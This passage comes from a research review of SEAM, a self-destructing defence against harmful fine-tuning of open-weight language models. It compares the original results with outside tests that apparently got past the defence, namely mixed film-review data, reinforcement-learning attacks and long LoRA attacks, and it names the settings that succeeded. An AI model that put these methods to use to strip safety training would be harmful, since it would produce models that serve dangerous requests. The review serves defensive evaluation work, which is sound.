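This is some of the best evidence for SEAM, because it shows that small steps delay the collapse but don't prevent it. But at both learning rates, HS came close to 10 before the model collapsed, and three measurements per learning rate are too few to find its peak.

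Three other variations failed. Random noise in the gradients made almost no difference. An attack that tried to realign the two gradients made the model collapse earlier, with a ZS of 25.6 instead of 39.3 at a learning rate of 8e-5. Freezing the middle layers made the collapse less severe, but HS never exceeded 6.7. The undefended model's scores in the frozen-layer comparison are identical to those from the ordinary attack, so Wang and colleagues probably didn't repeat the attack on the undefended model with frozen layers. This makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to SEAM and how much to a weaker attack.

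They also tried to repair a collapsed model by training it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, which were harmless, harmful or an even mixture. ZS rose from 24.5 to 25.8 at best. They estimate that the repair took 50 times as much computation as the attack, and it processed 500 times as many examples. They conclude that full repair may take about as much computation as training a new model, but a test with one learning rate and one dataset size is far too narrow to support that. The difficulty of repair also matters less than it seems to, because an attacker who has ruined one copy still has the file they downloaded and can start again with different settings.

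Finally, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked it with examples from the other seven. This addresses the worry that a defender can't foresee every kind of harm. At learning rates of 5e-5 and above, HS was 1.5 or less, so the protection carries over to other categories within BeaverTails. The weakest attack, at 2e-5, was more successful, with an HS of 11.7.

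### Results above the paper's own threshold

Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its HS is above 10 and its ZS is above 30. They write that none of the attacks they evaluated compromised the self-destructive model. This refers to the 11 main attacks on Llama-2-7b. Elsewhere in the paper, three results with SEAM's normal training objective meet the definition:

| Attack | SEAM HS | SEAM ZS | Undefended HS | Undefended ZS |
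|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3b, 1e-4 | 17.5 | 40.4 | 77.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, 5e-5 | 12.6 | 35.5 | 78.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama-2-7b, unseen categories, 2e-5 | 11.7 | 49.7 | 27.1 | 51.9 |

These are modest successes for the attacker. The two Llama 3 models with SEAM were less harmful after the attack than the undefended versions were before any attack (HS 26.4 and 30.7). The threshold for ability is also low, at five points above guessing. Llama-3.1-8b passed it with a ZS of 35.5, but an attacker would get a much worse model than the original. In the test with unseen categories, the attacked model kept nearly all its ability, but its HS was only just above the threshold for harmfulness.

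Still, the claim that no attack succeeds is too strong, and the margin is thinner than the main table suggests. Six more results have an HS between 9.4 and 9.9 and a ZS above 39, including the tests with mixed data and the ability penalty. Wang and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between runs. If they vary as much as the main results, some would have an HS above 10 in another run.

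The result for Llama-3.2-3b is the most worrying. The model resists the attack at a learning rate of 8e-5, with an HS of 6.5, and has collapsed at 2e-4. The attack succeeds at a learning rate between these two, which is where an attacker would search. Wang and colleagues tested only one learning rate in that range, so a finer search might find a worse result.

It is unclear how harmful the answers in these cases are. An attack on Qwen2.5-3b at 1e-4 gave an HS of 52.5 with a ZS of 25.7, so the classifier can give high scores to a model that has lost its abilities. Wang and colleagues say that answers are uninformative even when HS is high, and cite the check with GPT-4o. But that check covers only the standard attack on Llama-2-7b, where SEAM's HS never exceeded 5.5. Running GPT-4o on the answers from the two Llama 3 models would help show how harmful they are.

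Wang and colleagues acknowledge some limits. SEAM needs a harmless dataset, and they don't know which one would make the self-destruction strongest. They leave for future work attacks that target one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. All the attacks discussed here rely on fine-tuning, and an attack that edits the weights without fine-tuning got past SEAM. They lacked the computing power to test very large models. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and it lost the most ability before any attack.

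## Tests by other researchers

At least two other groups have trained models with SEAM and then attacked them. In both cases, the SEAM models ended up nearly as harmful as undefended ones. However, both groups used different attacks from those Wang and colleagues tried, and may have used a weaker form of SEAM.

### Harmful examples mixed into film reviews

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kevin Kuo, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav applied SEAM and four other defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples and 900 film reviews from SST-2, labelled by sentiment. The attack succeeded on 76.6% of harmful prompts with the undefended model, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR.

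This is almost the reverse of the ranking Wang and colleagues found, which put SEAM ahead of both TAR and Vaccine. Here Vaccine reached 56.8%, much better than SEAM. The attack recipe comes from the paper that introduced Vaccine. That may have helped Vaccine, but it doesn't explain SEAM's result.

Wang and colleagues had also hidden harmful examples among harmless ones, and SEAM's harmfulness score stayed below 10. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

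| | Wang and colleagues | Kuo, Smith and Yadav |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Data for SEAM's training | BeaverTails, Alpaca | Anthropic HH |
| SEAM training steps | 500 | 2,000 |
| Harmful share of attack data | up to 20% | 10% |
| Harmless attack data | Alpaca | SST-2 film reviews |
| Passes over the attack data | 1 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 5e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Measure of harm | average classifier rating | share of answers judged harmful |
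| Ability after the attack | unchanged | not reported |

The number of passes over the data may matter most. Kuo, Smith and Yadav used a smaller share of harmful data but trained their model on each harmful example 20 times. That comes to about 2,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with about 200 in Wang and colleagues' strongest mixed attack.

More passes could also change which examples most influence the training. An average step follows roughly $0.9\,g_r+0.1\,g_a$, where $g_r$ is the gradient on the reviews and $g_a$ is the gradient on the harmful examples. The reviews contribute most of the step at first, but labelling film reviews is easy, and once the model has learned it, $g_r$ becomes small and the harmful examples contribute most. The gradient on film reviews may also point in quite a different direction from the benign gradient used in SEAM's training. This explanation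 is plausible, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav did not measure the gradients.

The defence may also have been weaker. Anthropic HH consists of pairs of replies in which people marked the one they preferred. The rejected replies presumably served as SEAM's harmful examples, but a reply can be rejected without being harmful. The attack then used data from a different collection, BeaverTails. Wang and colleagues had tested SEAM on unseen kinds of harm, but only within BeaverTails.

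The pseudocode in Kuo, Smith and Yadav's paper also differs from the original method. It adds the self-destructive loss at full weight, while Wang and colleagues used a hundredth of that weight, and it applies the unlearning loss only to the model's final output instead of to every layer. These differences could be shorthand.

SEAM's training did affect their model. Before any attack, BeaverTails prompts succeeded 2% of the time with SEAM and 13% without. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.0% to 63.0%, close to the drop Wang and colleagues reported for a model of the same family and size. The model also wrongly refused 2.6% of ordinary instructions, up from 0.1%.

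Kuo, Smith and Yadav did not report the model's ability after fine-tuning, so we can't rule out that it collapsed. Their judge was a classifier trained on BeaverTails, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments a similar classifier gave a high score to a Qwen model that had collapsed. Still, collapse seems unlikely, since it did not happen in Wang and colleagues' own test with mixed data. The simpler reading is that SEAM failed to resist this attack and the model did not collapse.

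Both groups found that attacks that need no fine-tuning also get past SEAM, which Wang and colleagues did not design to stop such attacks. In their test, one such attack had a success rate of 0.98, which additional refusal training cut to 0.36.

### Attacks by reinforcement learning

The attacks described so far are supervised, meaning the attacker supplies harmful answers and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies only the requests. The model writes its own answers, a second model scores how harmful they are, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

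Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, attacked SEAM models in this way, using 4,000 requests from BeaverTails and four reinforcement-learning algorithms. An attack of 100 steps took less than two GPU-hours. They measured the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 dangerous requests. They also wrote a multiple-choice test, WMDP-evil, which puts questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity into openly malicious terms. Averaged over the four algorithms, the results after the attack were as follows, in per cent:

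| Model | Harmful answers, undefended | Harmful answers, SEAM | WMDP-evil, undefended | WMDP-evil, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75 | 70 | 51 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 68 | 65 | 52 |
| Ministral-8B | 84 | 76 | 47 | 41 |

Before the attack, the SEAM models gave harmful answers to at most 6% of the StrongREJECT requests and scored between 9% and 15% on WMDP-evil.

These models did not collapse. Feng and colleagues had a larger language model grade each answer from 0 to 10, with 0 for anything incoherent and higher grades for answers more useful to the person asking. On StrongREJECT, the attacked SEAM models averaged between 7.5 and 8.7, and the attacked undefended models between 8.9 and 9.3. This is much stronger evidence against SEAM than the film-review test because it shows the answers were both harmful and coherent.

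Feng and colleagues argue that defences can prepare for supervised fine-tuning because it moves the model towards fixed answers, whereas reinforcement learning explores many possible answers. SEAM's design suggests a more specific reason. The harmful gradient in SEAM's training comes from a fixed set of answers, but reinforcement learning computes its gradient from text the model has just written. Nothing in SEAM's training makes following that gradient damage general ability. The attack also used a very low learning rate, 1e-6, and a small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

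Wang and colleagues limit their threat model to supervised fine-tuning, so this result does not contradict their claims. But someone who has downloaded the weights can also use reinforcement learning. In Feng and colleagues' comparison on undefended models, reinforcement learning also worked better for attackers. Supervised attacks on Qwen2.5-7B at a learning rate of 1e-5 reduced its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 89% to 33%. Reinforcement learning left the score at 89% and made the model more harmful.

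The same paper gives a much worse picture of what SEAM costs before any attack. The table shows each score without SEAM and then with it, in per cent:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 → 66 | 45 → 37 | 91 → 56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 → 36 | 57 → 47 | 98 → 60 |
| Ministral-8B | 73 → 41 | 43 → 24 | 97 → 18 |

Wang and colleagues had found a loss of only 2.6 points on Qwen2.5-7b, and their SEAM version of Llama-2 refused fewer safe prompts than the original. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, and they tested GSM8K, which requires several steps of written reasoning, only after fine-tuning the model on it. But MMLU-Pro is also multiple-choice, and scores on it fell by 8 to 18 points.

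Feng and colleagues may not have run SEAM as its inventors intended. They report using the original code and default settings, but they say that the unlearning loss trains the model to refuse and the utility preservation loss maintains performance on harmless instructions. In the original method, the utility preservation loss trains the model to refuse. If they ran what they describe, they tested a different defence. Their Qwen2.5-7B model with SEAM was also slightly more harmful before the attack than the original model, which is odd for a method that includes refusal training. Like Wang and colleagues, they were comparing rival defences with their own.

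That defence, TokenBuncher, trains the model to give nearly the same answer every time to a harmful request, which leaves few different answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce. An attacker might get around this by starting with supervised fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues therefore added part of SEAM to a TokenBuncher model, keeping the self-destructive loss and the refusal training but leaving out the unlearning loss. They attacked the combined model with up to 2,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, followed by 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

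Even a little supervised training now caused a large loss of mathematical ability, and more training reduced it further. An attacker could still make the model about as harmful as an undefended one, but only with a severe loss of ability. This is the best outside support for SEAM's central idea, because it did not rely on the unlearning loss. However, a model defended by TokenBuncher alone also lost ability under this attack, so SEAM accounts for only some of the damage.

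### Longer attacks on related defences

CTRAP and SDD, the two 2025 defences closest to SEAM in aim, have undergone tests that SEAM has not. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue. Real harmful fine-tuning should then push the model towards the same useless output. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated harmless text. Fine-tuning it to give harmful answers should then damage its general ability to follow instructions.

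Zloczower and colleagues tested both, along with four defences of other kinds, by training for longer. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples (3,375 steps), measuring harmfulness and ability at 21 points. Six defences, four models and three learning rates gave 72 runs on defended models. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

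The self-destruction was often mild. On the Zephyr-7B model, at the highest learning rate, the CTRAP model's harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while its average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 57% to 50%. On Llama-3.1-8B at the same learning rate, all six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

Harmfulness increased in all 72 runs, but this result is less decisive than it sounds because the smallest increase was only 0.02 and some models lost much of their ability. A defence called VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. Zloczower and colleagues also ran each attack with only one random seed.

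They did not test SEAM, but they class it with SDD as a "coupling trap" and expect such protection to wear off as training continues. In Wang and colleagues' longest attacks, of up to 50,000 steps, the model collapsed instead. Both can be true, because the coupling only has to last until the model is ruined, as it did in those attacks.

SEAM's protection against LoRA came from resistance alone, and that kind of protection wore off in most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs. A long LoRA attack on SEAM would therefore be a particularly useful test.

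### Searching for settings that avoid collapse

An attacker would look for settings that make a self-destructing model harmful without ruining it. The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues runs this kind of search. If a run ruins the model, the benchmark doesn't count it as a success and the search continues.

Besides the ready-made defended models, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves: Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, T-Vaccine and TAR. SEAM and CTRAP were not among the seven. SDD gave almost no protection. On both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the SDD-defended model's average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

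Their results also show that models without self-destruct training can collapse. When they chose the most harmful setting regardless of lost ability, full fine-tuning reduced the undefended Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. When they applied their usual limit of a tenth on lost ability, they still found attacks that made the model very harmful. Attackers therefore already have reason to search for settings that avoid collapse, and SEAM protects a model only if all such settings fail. The successful attack on Llama-3.2-3b in Wang and colleagues' own experiments suggests that some may work.

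Defenders can also search for better settings, which matters because outside researchers may have run SEAM with settings that did not suit their models. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR separately for each model. Tuning sometimes helped a great deal against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the tuned Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with or without tuning.
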